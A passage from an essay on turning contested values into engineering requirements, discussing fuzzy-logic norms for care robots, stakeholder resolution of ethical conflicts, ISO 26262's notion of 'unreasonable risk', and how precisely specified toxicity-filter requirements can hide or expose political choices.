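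Assadi and Inverardi (2026), in *Fuzzy Representation of Norms*, hope to resolve ethical dilemmas by writing SLEEC rules in fuzzy logic, which allows a statement to be partly true. Fuzzy logic suits a vague word like "undressed", since someone in a dressing gown is perhaps half undressed. It is less clear how fuzzy logic would help when people disagree about whether consent or monitoring comes first, because someone would still have to choose the numbers that favour one or the other.

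Townsend and colleagues, who developed the method, don't claim that it ends such disputes. They value dialogue because it makes the resulting rules more legitimate, but warn that it can expose deeper disagreement than anyone expected and that people may have to live with some moral conflicts. In a later paper, *Normative conflict resolution through human–autonomous agent interaction*, Townsend, Parnell and colleagues (2025) consider a robot whose user refuses her medicine. Human stakeholders choose between respecting her autonomy and preventing harm, taking into account how critical the medicine is, and the robot carries out their choice. The researchers explicitly do not claim that the choice is morally correct.

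They ask the stakeholders to choose as if they didn't know their own place in society, a device Rawls called the *veil of ignorance*. This may make the choice fairer. But they report that people who choose this way are more likely to give priority to whoever is worst off, so a team that adopts the device has already leaned towards one view of fairness.

If the stakeholders can't agree, Calinescu and colleagues are willing to cancel the project, and they call that a positive outcome. For a new kind of care robot, cancelling is often right. But if the forum gives up on its filter because the panel is deadlocked over the compliment, the abuse that Ines and Paul both object to also stays up.

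### "Unreasonable risk"

Safety engineering has always relied on a value term. ISO 26262, the safety standard for road vehicles, defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk. A risk is unreasonable, roughly, if society's moral ideas make it unacceptable in the circumstances. That definition sounds very open to dispute, but carmakers have worked with the standard since 2011.

One reason is that engineers rarely have to apply the phrase directly. They rate how severe the injuries from a hazard could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily people could avoid the harm. A table then converts the ratings into a grade from A to D, which determines how strict the development process must be. A hazard with the worst rating on all three scales gets a D, and lowering any one rating by a step makes it a C. Engineers can disagree about the ratings, but mostly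 over facts, and the standard's writers made the value judgment when they drew up the table.

People also agree about what the harm is. Those who accept different levels of risk still count a broken leg as an injury, so they differ over how much risk is too much and can compromise on a number. The risk of ordinary driving provides a benchmark because society already tolerates it. Some people think it shouldn't, but they seldom sit on standards committees. Until recently, a driver could also deal with whatever the engineers had left unspecified.

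Few of these advantages carry over to toxicity. A team could draw up a similar table for comments, but when they rated the compliment's severity, Ines would call it a real injury and Paul would say there was nothing to rate. Driverless cars may also strain the standard, since they remove the person who used to interpret what counts as reasonable on the road.

### Does the requirement disguise a political choice?

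A requirement full of version numbers, coefficients and error rates looks like engineering. Critics may object that it disguises a political choice, because people who hear that the filter "passed verification" will assume somebody has proved it right. The engineer may come to believe this too. The part of the work that produces numbers gets the budget and the attention. A company criticised for hiding a compliment can answer that it complied with its policy.

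Skirpan and Gorelick (2017) raised a similar concern in *The Authority of "Fair" in Machine Learning*. They objected that any engineer with a dataset could build her own idea of fairness into a system without allowing for disagreement, and argued that whoever takes a stance on fairness claims an authority that may or may not be legitimate. Nearly everyone agrees on the goal of finding tumours in scans, they noted, but many people dispute the goal of predicting who will reoffend. They proposed that a system can be fair only if its builders justify their definition for the setting and the people it affects have a way to assent or dissent. The filter's requirement provides for both, through the panel's reasons and the appeals.

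One can reply to critics of precise requirements that a vague requirement still depends on a choice among the annotators' labels, but hides it. Writing down the policy, the panel and the date lets critics see that choice and challenge it, as they could when the weights used to allocate donated lungs in the United States were published.

The reply seems right, but only if people outside the company can read the record. The public wording matters too. A company with impeccable internal documents can still advertise that its filter "removes 90% of toxic comments", which presents the panel's decision as a fact about toxicity. It could instead say that the filter hides 90% of the comments that breach Policy 3.2, and print the policy beside the claim.

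Recording the definition also leaves out the earlier decision to build the system. Skirpan and Gorelick describe how users objected to Facebook classifying teenagers by whether they felt "insecure" or "worthless". Facebook could have published a definition of "worthless", trained annotators to apply it, and shown equal error rates for boys and girls. Its users would presumably still have objected, because they didn't want the company to sort teenagers this way at all. An engineer who wants a complete record should therefore include the decision to build the system, who made it, and how people who oppose having a filter can say so.
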